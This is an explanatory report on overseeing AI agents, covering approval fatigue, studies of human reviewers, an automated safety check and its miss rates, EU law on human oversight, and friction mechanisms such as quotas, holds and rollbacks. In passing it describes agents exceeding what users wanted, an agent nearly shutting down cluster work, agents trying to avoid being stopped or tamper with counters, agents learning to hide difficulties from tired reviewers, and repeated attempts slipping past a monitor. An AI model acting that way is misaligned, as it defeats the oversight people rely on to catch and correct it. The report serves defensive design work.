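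Approval prompts can protect people from their own agents' mistakes, but they offer little protection from people who use agents to do harm. The prompt normally goes to the person who gave the agent its task, so it is a poor substitute for a helper who is reluctant to take part. If a company director tells an agent to backdate invoices and it asks for permission, she will click "allow".

### Why people approve almost everything

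Most published figures on approval prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all actions, and so will someone who refuses one action in 1,000 at random.

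Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. About 62% had at some point switched prompts off or told the program to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval.

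In 31 cases the prompt gave the user too little information. A prompt usually shows a command without explaining what it will do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain anything, and the user would have to read it to find out. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in products on the market show only a raw command on a single line, which is less information than any other common form of approval gives.

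Claude Code can also describe in ordinary language what it intends to do over many steps, which gives users more information to judge. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Part of the gap must exist because people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different approach, but seldom have any reason to refuse a routine command. But plans also arrive less often and are easier to understand.

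Approving commands one at a time has another weakness, because several harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. Researchers have begun to test approval screens that address this. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each judged an agent's requests on one of four screens. Two screens contained the same facts, but one listed them by time and the other grouped them to show what the agent's actions would do together.

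### One dangerous command

Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires inserting an action they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

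Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous commands. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate AI system that judges an agent's actions before they run, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. The drop among testers fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after seeing many prompts, most of them harmless.

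| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The check and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check caught and 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

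Anthropic has an interest in this result. Customers who see fewer prompts can leave agents running for longer, and the company reports that business users of the check complete about 25% more code changes. A company may also test a check on the kinds of danger it designed the check to catch. In a harder test, described in Anthropic's March account, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

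The testers had little at stake, because they were not working on their own code and a wrong approval in a test environment would not harm them. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than an ordinary user at the end of a long day. The drop from 17% to 5% may also exaggerate the effect of fatigue, because someone who approves prompts without reading them reaches 50 sooner.

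These doubts matter less because the gap is so wide. To match the check, people working on their own code would have to refuse dangerous commands six and a half times as often as the testers did. That seems unlikely for the average user but plausible for an expert reviewing a few changes to a system she knows well.

Such a low catch rate also makes each dangerous action expensive to stop. Suppose a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour answers 200 prompts a day at ten seconds each, and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. The prompts cost her employer about $33 a day. If she catches 13.6% of the dangerous actions, she will stop one about every 37 working days, at a cost of roughly $1,200. If she caught 60%, stopping each one would cost about $280. Preventing the loss of a live database is worth far more than either figure, but preventing a mistake in a developer's own files is often worth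 less.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which a person had approved the actions and 2.4% of those that used the check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to the task. The flagging alone could also produce such a gap. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 sessions with human approval and 2,600 with the check, and 63 in each group contained serious harm, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the number of harmful sessions was the same.

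### Reviewers who did better

An independent experiment found that people can do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

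These participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain words, and the participants had nothing to do but supervise. More than a third of the actions were ones they should have questioned, which also helped, because people are worse at spotting something that almost never appears.

An action can also go beyond the task without being dangerous, and some approvals were probably deliberate. Of the people who judged every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

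In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked people about the other ten, which included all seven that went beyond the task. They blocked 53.9%, slightly fewer than the people who saw all 18, so reducing the number of prompts did not make people stricter. A third group set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40%. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task when the assistant asked. Yan assigned some of them without randomisation to make the group larger, so comparisons with this group are a little less reliable.

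### Attention as a limited budget

If each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about more actions could let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this. A reviewer who has already judged *ℓ* actions catches a dangerous one with probability

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she has judged *C* actions. Each action after that lowers her chance of catching a dangerous one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

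Turan applied the model to 125 sample actions that an automated guard had scored for risk. With *C* at 25, asking the reviewer about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy was to ask about the riskiest 64% of actions and allow the rest automatically, which reduced that share to 42%. With *C* at 50, asking about every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through, and the best policy, which was to ask about the riskiest 72%, let 22% through. These failure rates are high because Turan chose difficult examples, two-thirds of which counted as dangerous.

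A day with fewer dangers shows the mechanism more clearly. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions, ten of them dangerous, and *C* is 25.

| Actions the reviewer sees | Dangerous ones among them | She catches | Get through in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 10 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 50 chosen by a good guard | 9 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 50 chosen at random | 2.5 | 2.2 | 7.8 |

Asking about fewer actions saves users time, but it makes them safer only if the guard picks those actions well. In this example, the 50 actions have to include at least five of the ten dangerous ones, or it would be safer for the reviewer to see everything.

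Turan is clear that the model is a simulation and did not measure anyone. It assumes that people tire, so it can't be evidence that they do. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses anything. Anthropic's testers were far from that, refusing only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. If the reviewer in the table caught 17% of what she saw and never tired, she would catch 1.5 of the nine dangerous actions the good guard showed her. For people like those testers, fatigue is the smaller part of the problem. They need fewer prompts, but they also need prompts they can understand and a reason to read them.

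Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The pragmatic one called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less often, but any guard has to reflect someone's idea of acceptable risk.

### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of them with many years of experience. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, worked out a plan with it, and checked the results afterwards, but they rarely watched it work. One said that following and criticising every step was not feasible for someone who had to move fast.

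Their checks relied on shortcuts. Many took the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or treated code that passed its tests as correct. They skimmed summaries of the changes. They also tended to trust an agent more when they knew less about the subject, which is when its mistakes are hardest to see. One had released a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed, although agreement means little if both tend to make the same mistakes.

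Some were much stricter. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on somebody knowing what the code did. Reviewing code this way takes a lot of time, partly because an agent asked to fix one fault may also change other things, and the reviewer then has to start again.

Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same company as the interviewers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, so it was fairly safe not to watch the agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts a necessary adaptation rather than laziness. That seems fair for small tasks whose results a developer can inspect before using them, but less so for a task that runs for hours and changes things outside the developer's own files along the way.

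Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked specifically about prompts in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

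About 77% of the same people said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on their own projects. These answers support the suspicion that Anthropic's testers were less careful than they would have been with their own systems. They also mean that a prompt about a routine action gets little scrutiny and makes the next prompt more tiresome.

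### Keeping reviewers alert

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to take over. The paper lists more than 20 remedies, several of which deliberately make approval harder. It tests none of the remedies, though some are based on earlier experiments.

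One remedy is to have the reviewer record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that it does not sway her. This has some of the best evidence. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind and found that people relied less on an AI adviser's wrong advice. The method would not work for individual commands, since a developer who had to write each command before seeing the agent's version might as well do the work herself. It could suit plans, or a few important decisions a day.

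Another approach is to ask the reviewer a question at a high-stakes moment, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Researchers have tried similar questions with people using AI search tools, but that does not show that the questions help anyone notice a dangerous command. A reviewer who has to answer the same question 50 times a day will probably start typing whatever dismisses it.

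Planted errors are mistakes deliberately put into an agent's output to test whether the reviewer catches them. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention, and a company would not need many. If it planted five, fewer than 1% of reviewers who catch 90% of errors would miss three or more, compared with 98% of reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. It is less clear whether knowing about planted errors makes people more careful with real ones, since they might just learn what the planted ones look like. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

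Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with an agent and without one. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulator. Those who did the task by hand for ten minutes noticed more of the automation's later failures than those who only monitored. The result is encouraging, but the study concerned gauges, not software. A large company could rotate its reviewers, but a developer working alone has nobody to swap with.

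Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. In the 2021 experiment, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Users who find ordinary prompts tiresome already switch them off, so a company that added harder ones might lose customers to a rival that did not. Employers who would suffer the consequences of a serious mistake are the most likely to keep such measures in place.

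Poor review could also make agents worse. If a developer trains agents on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to write confident, simple plans that hide difficulties. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, not an observed effect.

Mitchell and colleagues' claim about lasting loss of skill is harder to assess. Part of its support comes from a blog post, a comment in an online forum and a study of brain activity in people writing essays. Critics could argue that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent proposes an action that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. That is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it does not show that they will fail to adapt.

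### What an automated check can replace

In August 2026 Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The check restores filtering with far less friction than prompts. In Anthropic's March tests it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. The company says the check has stopped an agent at Anthropic from shutting down work on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training runs in progress.

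The check has less information than the user about what she wanted. In most of the failures Anthropic examined for its March account, the check correctly identified an action as risky but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had told the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. If she had read a prompt asking her to approve the overwrite, she could have said at once that she had not meant that.

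The check also doesn't give anyone time to think. It mainly looks for actions that the user did not authorise, so it may not slow down a furious employee who clearly tells an agent to publish a colleague's court records. With an approval prompt, she would have had to confirm the action, but this would have given her only a few seconds to reconsider if she answered as quickly as people usually do. Anthropic keeps some friction for a few kinds of action. For example, a user who wants to send secrets to an outside service has to switch the check off or run the command herself.

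When an automated check allows an action, a log may record it, but no person decides on it, sees it or remembers it. The user can still be responsible for the task she set, even though she never saw the step that did the damage. How much is lost depends on what she would have noticed and remembered if she had been asked to approve each action. Someone who approves 97% of prompts, and only half-reads most of them, could not later describe much of what she agreed to. Holding her responsible for all of it mostly protects the company that wrote the prompts.

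A single check that serves many users also makes the same mistakes for all of them. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked the check with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour, and it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of getting past the check, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 77%. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, which would cut that chance to about 20%. This uses a person's attention better than asking about every command, because the prompts are rare and the repeated blocks give the person a reason to be suspicious.

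Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The March account says the check is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". This advice seems at odds with the finding that people miss 86% of dangerous commands, but it makes sense if people who review a few important requests about a system they know well do much better than testers who click through dozens. That is plausible, but neither Anthropic's experiment nor Yan's tested it.

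### Human oversight in European law

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, official text as of July 2026). Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The article also addresses inattentive reviewers by requiring that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

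Many systems used in hiring, education and policing count as high-risk. The rules usually won't cover a coding agent, even if it can delete a company's database.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The EU had planned to apply all of the Act by August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the timetable, explains that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will assess compliance.

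Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not change much. A third of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed knew they had become less careful, but evidently this had not stopped them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. An employer who expects a reviewer to clear 300 cases a day can undo the provider's safeguards. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch, though a regulator could still ask for the results of planted-error tests as evidence that people can oversee a system "effectively".

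Article 14 requires a second person to check matches only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each catches 60% of false matches and they judge independently, together they will catch 84%. If each catches only 13.6%, together they will catch 25%. The benefit will be smaller if each relaxes because the other is also checking. EU or national law may waive the requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can get someone detained or deported.

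## Fees, quotas, waiting periods and reversible actions

Some ways of restoring friction don't need anyone's attention at each step, as an approval prompt does. A speed bump slows every car, even if the driver missed the sign, and software can include similar mechanisms.

*Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), by the law professor Paul Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle, gives the fullest account of such devices. They noticed that programmers, who learn early to avoid waste, sometimes build it in on purpose. They define a desirably inefficient system as one that uses more time, energy or storage than a basic problem requires, in order to solve a related problem that involves human values or judgment. With email, the basic problem is delivery, which a machine can confirm, and the harder, related problem is keeping out spam, which requires people to decide what counts as spam. Ohm and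 Frankle use "inefficient" as a programmer would, and they acknowledge that an economist might call a system efficient if it solves the harder problem well.

Four design patterns recur in the examples. Most of the systems filter users by placing a much heavier burden on unwanted ones than on welcome ones. The systems also have to withstand people who try to get round them, and some designers use hardware for this because it is harder to alter than software. Designers can also adjust how much friction a system imposes. In 2018, an iPhone user who entered nine wrong passcodes had to wait a total of 96 minutes, and Apple has since raised that to more than twelve hours. Many of the systems also work without a central authority.

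Filtering is the hardest of these to get right, because the friction has to limit something that harmful acts depend on more than good ones do, such as speed or volume.

### Thirty-eight miles of cable

The American stock exchange IEX filters by speed. When a pension fund wants to buy a lot of shares, its broker usually splits the order among several exchanges, and the pieces arrive at slightly different times. A high-frequency trader who sees the first piece can reach the other exchanges before the remaining pieces do, buy the shares there and sell them to the fund at a higher price.

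IEX therefore routes all communication with the exchange through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 millionths of a second. By the time a fast trader learns of a purchase on IEX, the other pieces of the order have reached the other exchanges. The delay ruins a strategy that depends on being a few millionths of a second ahead, but a fund that sent 1,000 orders one after another would lose only about a third of a second.

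IEX could have produced the same delay for less money with a line of code, but Ohm and Frankle think its cable is harder to change on a whim and easier for an outsider to inspect. High-frequency traders have complained that IEX is unfair to them because they paid for their speed.

Ohm and Frankle suggest using longer delays to protect privacy. If face recognition services had to wait at least four minutes before answering, a stalker could not identify a stranger walking past, and someone sorting holiday photographs would hardly notice the delay. But the stalker could still take a picture today and come back tomorrow with a name. A fixed delay hinders only people in a hurry, including honest ones such as a paramedic trying to identify an unconscious patient.

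An agent's search of court records is seldom urgent, so a one-hour wait for the whole job would not deter its user. A one-hour wait for each file would have more effect, because a historian who wants one file would wait an hour, while someone who wants four hundred would wait almost 17 days. This would restore much of the protection that the paper archive gave, as long as nobody could split the requests across a hundred accounts and finish in four hours.

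### Postage paid in computing time

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a way to filter email by volume. Sending a message cost almost nothing, so they suggested that the sender's computer should have to do a little work each time:

1. The sender's computer turns the message, the recipient's address and the time into a puzzle.
2. It solves the puzzle, which takes several seconds, and sends the answer with the message.
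3. The recipient's computer checks the answer, which takes almost no time, and rejects the message if the answer is wrong or out of date.

The sender must solve a new puzzle for each recipient, so a spammer can't reuse one answer a million times. In a simple later version, the sender's computer tries one number after another until a standard formula, applied to the number and the message details, gives a result that starts with enough zeros. Finding a result that starts with 20 binary zeros takes about a million attempts on average, and each extra zero doubles that number. The recipient needs only one calculation to check the answer.

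Ohm and Frankle compare this to a tax that people must pay but nobody collects. A real charge for email would waste less, but collecting it would require a central system, which email doesn't have. Puzzles don't need one, because any recipient can check that the sender has solved the puzzle.

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton explained the flaw in the idea in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). They calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be if spammers solved puzzles on hijacked computers. The two answers were similar. They then found from a large internet provider's records that puzzles this hard would prevent a significant number of honest customers from sending as much email as they already did.

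In a hypothetical example, each email requires the sender's computer to solve a puzzle that takes ten seconds. One computer can then send 8,640 emails a day, so a spammer who wants to send a million a day needs about 116 computers. That expense might ruin his business. But if he controls 10,000 hijacked computers, he can send 86 million emails a day while their owners pay for the electricity. Limiting him to a million would require puzzles that take over 14 minutes each. An ordinary person's 30 daily emails would then keep her computer busy for seven hours, and a charity with one computer would need 20 days to send a newsletter to 2,000 supporters.

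Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in 2006 that the system could work if senders with a good record got easier puzzles. It probably could, but most of the filtering would then depend on senders' records rather than on the puzzles.

Some open-source projects now put similar puzzles in front of their websites to slow down AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. If computing costs 5 cents an hour, solving a one-second puzzle for each of a million pages costs about $14. The puzzles may stop a badly written crawler that can't solve them, but $14 will not deter a company that wants the pages.

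Puzzles are even less suited to acts that bring in more money each time. In the example of false refund claims, an agent cut the cost of the effort for each claim from $100 to $1. Adding back the $99 with puzzles, at the same price for computing, would take almost 2,000 hours of computing for every claim, including honest ones. Captchas, which ask visitors to read distorted text or pick out pictures of cats, were supposed to be easy for people and hard for machines, but AI systems can now solve many of them.

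### Deposits

A refundable deposit filters by quality, because careless submissions are rejected more often. Suppose again that acceptance is worth $100, that a serious submission has a 50% chance and a careless one a 5% chance, and that an agent can write either for almost nothing. Everyone pays a $6 deposit and loses it if the reviewers reject the submission. A careless sender expects to gain $5 and lose $5.70, so he stops, while a serious sender still submits because he expects to gain $50 and lose $3.

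A plain $6 fee would also stop the careless sender, but it would cost the serious sender twice as much on average as the deposit. The deposit could restore some of the signal that cover letters have lost, because someone who pays it probably believes the submission is good.

Like any charge, a deposit is hardest on people with little money. It also gives the institution a reason to reject more submissions, unless the institution passes the forfeited deposits on to somebody else. A student who finds a flaw in a program but isn't sure it matters might keep quiet rather than risk $6, even though the maintainers would have wanted to know. The maintainers could return the deposit for honest mistakes, but they would then have to judge honesty as well as accuracy.

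### Forwarding on WhatsApp

Quotas limit volume directly. In 2018 false rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp in India and led to a series of mob killings. WhatsApp began testing a limit on forwarding the same day the Indian government warned it might sue (Fortune, 2018). Users could forward a message to 20 chats at once in most countries and to five in India. WhatsApp later extended the limit of five to everyone (*More changes to forwarding*, 2018, updated January 2019). In April 2020 it added a stricter limit of one chat at a time for messages that people had already forwarded many times.

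WhatsApp says that total forwarding fell by 25% worldwide after the earlier limits. About two weeks after the stricter limit, it announced a 70% fall in "highly forwarded" messages, according to The Next Web (2020). These are large effects for such a small obstacle, but both figures come from the company, and neither shows how much of the drop was in false messages. Much of the 70% fall may also have come from the cap itself rather than from people choosing to forward less. If people had been sending each of these messages to an average of 3.3 chats at a time, the new limit would have cut forwards by 70% even if they pressed "forward" as often as before.

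*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) estimated the effect of forwarding limits on false news with a simulation built from the membership of about 6,500 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The simulation treated a rumour like an infection that could pass to everyone in a group. Limiting forwards to five slowed the rumour about tenfold, and up to a hundredfold in some comparisons with the original limit of 256. A catchy enough rumour still reached the whole network.

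Slowing a rumour may still be enough to stop it, because most rumours lose their appeal quickly. About 80% of the images in the data disappeared within two days. But a limit offers little protection against a rumour that people keep wanting to share. In the simulation with a forwarding limit of five, a rumour that stayed interesting for 150 rounds reached almost everyone. De Freitas Melo and colleagues suggest that WhatsApp could use the delay to restrict suspicious messages before they spread further.

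Determined people can also get round the limits. Someone who wants to reach 100 chats can forward a message to five of them 20 times. Gordon-Tapiero, Ohm and Ramaswami (2023), in *Fact and Friction*, examined WhatsApp's code and, with only modest technical skill, defeated both the limits and the counter that tracks a message's forwards. They also found apps that ignored the limits. They concluded that the friction probably slows ordinary users who spread false news unknowingly, but not the motivated people who create it.

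The check is weak partly because it happens on the user's own phone, where she can replace the app. Traders can't replace the cable in IEX's box. A limit on an agent is similarly weak if it is stored on a computer the agent controls, so the service the agent is trying to use is a better place to enforce it.

### One person, many accounts

Per-person quotas also fail when one person can pose as many people. *Covert Campaigns* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recommends that messaging services strictly limit account creation to hinder fake accounts and "phone farms", in which one operator runs many phones. arXiv's cap has a milder version of this problem among co-authors.

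In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose identity binding, which links agents to the people or companies behind them. Somebody confirms who the user is, then attaches that identity to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. Chan and colleagues compare this to a car's number plate, which lets the police, but not passers-by, find out who owns the car.

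In the earlier notation, identity binding mainly raises *p*, the chance of having to pay a penalty. It also makes quotas harder to evade, because one person's thousand agents can share one quota. If a court archive allowed each person 20 files a day, someone who wanted 400 would need 20 days, however many agents she used.

It works less well against criminals, who can steal identities or pay other people to lend theirs. It also creates records of who did what, which a government might buy as it buys location data. It helps little unless many services adopt it, because an agent turned away by one archive can go to another that hasn't adopted it. Chan and colleagues point out that two of their other proposals are useful even if few adopt them. An oversight layer lets a user or manager intervene in an agent's actions, and a rollback undoes what the agent has done. A company can install both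 for its own agents without waiting for anyone else.

### Halts in markets and holds on payments

Stock markets have used automatic halts, known as "circuit breakers", since the crash of October 1987. Under current American rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes for the day. Trading stopped at the 7% threshold four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

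The clearest example of a halt that seems to have worked is a five-second pause in trading on 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes, partly because of automated trading. The pause was automatic and applied to the main stock index futures, which are contracts on the future level of the S&P 500. Their price began to recover when trading resumed. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling, a few of them to one cent. Regulators found this persuasive enough to introduce pauses for individual shares too, although it was not a controlled experiment.

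China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt in stock trading after a 5% fall and closure for the day after 7%. The two thresholds were so close together that when trading resumed after the first halt, investors rushed to sell before the second. The market closed early twice in four days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. People who expect a halt may rush to do what it is meant to slow down. The user of an agent with a daily spending limit might likewise rush through a purchase before the limit took effect, even though the agent itself wouldn't panic.

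A hold on a payment gives the payer time to reconsider and the bank a chance to refuse. Since October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to delay a payment for up to four working days. Previously they had to complete or refuse it by the end of the next working day. In the same month, Britain also began requiring banks to repay most victims tricked into sending money, up to £85,000, so a later fall in losses would be weak evidence that the holds worked.

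A hold helps more the sooner victims realise what has happened. Under the earlier formula for fading impulses, a three-day hold would stop 87.5% of the payments if half of the victims realised within a day, but only about 7% if it took a month for half to realise, as it might in a long romance scam. Fraudsters also coach victims to reassure the bank.

Holds inevitably delay honest payments too. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's software flags 60% of the fraudulent ones and 1% of the others, the bank will hold about 17 honest payments for each fraudulent one. That may be acceptable if the fraud would have cost someone her savings and the honest payments are only delayed. But one of those 17 may be a deposit on a house, and the buyer could lose the house if the deposit arrives late.

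### Making mistakes reversible

Fees, quotas and waiting periods all add friction before or during an action. Reversibility adds very little friction beforehand, so it avoids most of the waste that counts against queues and forms in the net-value test. In the damage formula, it reduces the harm from each destroyed record but doesn't change the rate of destruction or the response time.

Amazon's cloud service uses staged deletion for encryption keys, because anyone who loses a key also loses the data it protects. When a customer asks to delete a key, the service disables it immediately but waits between 7 and 30 days before destroying it. Any program that still needs the key stops working, so the customer discovers the mistake while she can still correct it. A recycle bin also delays permanent deletion, but people may not notice that a file is missing until it is too late to recover it.

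An agent must not be able to skip the waiting period. If it can both delete files and empty the bin, it may do both when told to free up space. During the wait, the owner has to pay to store data she no longer wants, and someone who has asked a company to erase his personal details may not want them kept for another 30 days.

A rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state, so its usefulness depends on how often someone saves one. If a company makes one backup each night, restoring it after a failure at a random time will erase 12 hours of work on average, including good changes that people made. A log that records each change separately lets the company reverse only the agent's changes, unless other people have since built on them. Chan and colleagues note that being able to undo a decision doesn't settle when someone should undo it. If shoppers could cancel any purchase by blaming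 their agent, some would do so dishonestly.

Some "undo" functions are short delays. Gmail, for example, lets users take back an email by holding it for up to 30 seconds before sending it. Nobody can undo a leak or a threat, and money that has left the country is hard to recover, so a company could add friction before acts like these. An agent could edit a draft freely, for instance, but have to wait an hour before publishing it.

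### Limits on what one agent may change

A limit on total changes sets a maximum on the damage an agent can do before someone checks its work. If an agent must pause after changing 100 records, it can damage at most 100, whether it changes 10 records a minute or 10,000. Unlike an alarm, the limit doesn't depend on a quick human response, because the agent stays paused until someone arrives.

The limit has to count effects rather than commands, since one command can delete a whole database. It also has to apply to the combined effects of agents that work together. About 700 agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face, and the company counted about 17,600 actions, or roughly 25 per agent. If the agents had shared the work evenly, a limit of 25 actions each would have blocked almost none of them. A limit of 1,000 actions for the whole test would have paused it after about six hours at the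 average pace, as long as the agents couldn't tamper with the counter.

With a limit as low as 100 changes, an agent correcting 100,000 addresses would pause 1,000 times, and the person responsible would soon approve each batch without looking, as happens with approval prompts. One solution is to let the batches grow. If the agent pauses after 10 changes, then 100, then 1,000, then 10,000, it can finish the job with only four pauses. A mistake that affects every address will probably show up in the first ten. A rare mistake may not appear until the last batch, which is also the largest, so the company still needs a backup.

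### A duty to be stoppable

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), law professor Oren Perez argues that stopping an AI system takes more than a stop button. The law also has to settle who may use the button, what evidence justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts. The paper opens with an escalator accident near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than 20 minutes riders passed him, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The safeguard failed even though the danger was visible and anyone had the authority to press the button.

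Stopping an agent is usually harder. Its user, the model's developer and the company that rents out the computers may each control only part of it, so a stop in one place can leave it running in another. It may also try to avoid being stopped. Perez used two language models to classify reports of AI incidents, and they classified roughly 80% of 1,213 cases as ones where nobody had stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it but did not, the missing element was mostly technical for agents and mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harm.

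The 80% figure probably exaggerates how rarely people stop AI systems in time, because people seldom report an incident when someone stops an agent before it does any damage. The survey of the law doesn't have this problem. Only seven of the 40 laws and other governance documents it covers, from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains who should coordinate a stop or when the system may start again.

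Perez proposes a legal duty to keep agents stoppable at every point where someone could halt them, and emergency powers to order computing infrastructure providers to stop them. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have a right to see the evidence. Human helpers could refuse to carry out a harmful task, and the proposal would restore some of the protection lost when agents replaced them, because several organisations could each stop the task. Each organisation would also gain power over lawful users.

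Such a power can be blunt. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and the public version did not return worldwide until 1 July. Perez notes that the order relied on export controls rather than any law about stopping AI. Companies that can stop a single user or kind of task are less likely to have to stop all of them.

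### The cost of going first

A company that adds friction may lose customers to one that doesn't. MediaPost's *Science Friction*, a trade column, argues that technology platforms will not add friction against their business interests until the law makes them. In Speculative Friction's interview *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, the legal scholar Brett Frischmann likewise says that market incentives push designers away from it. He wants friction only in selected places, just as speed bumps are put on residential streets but not on motorways.

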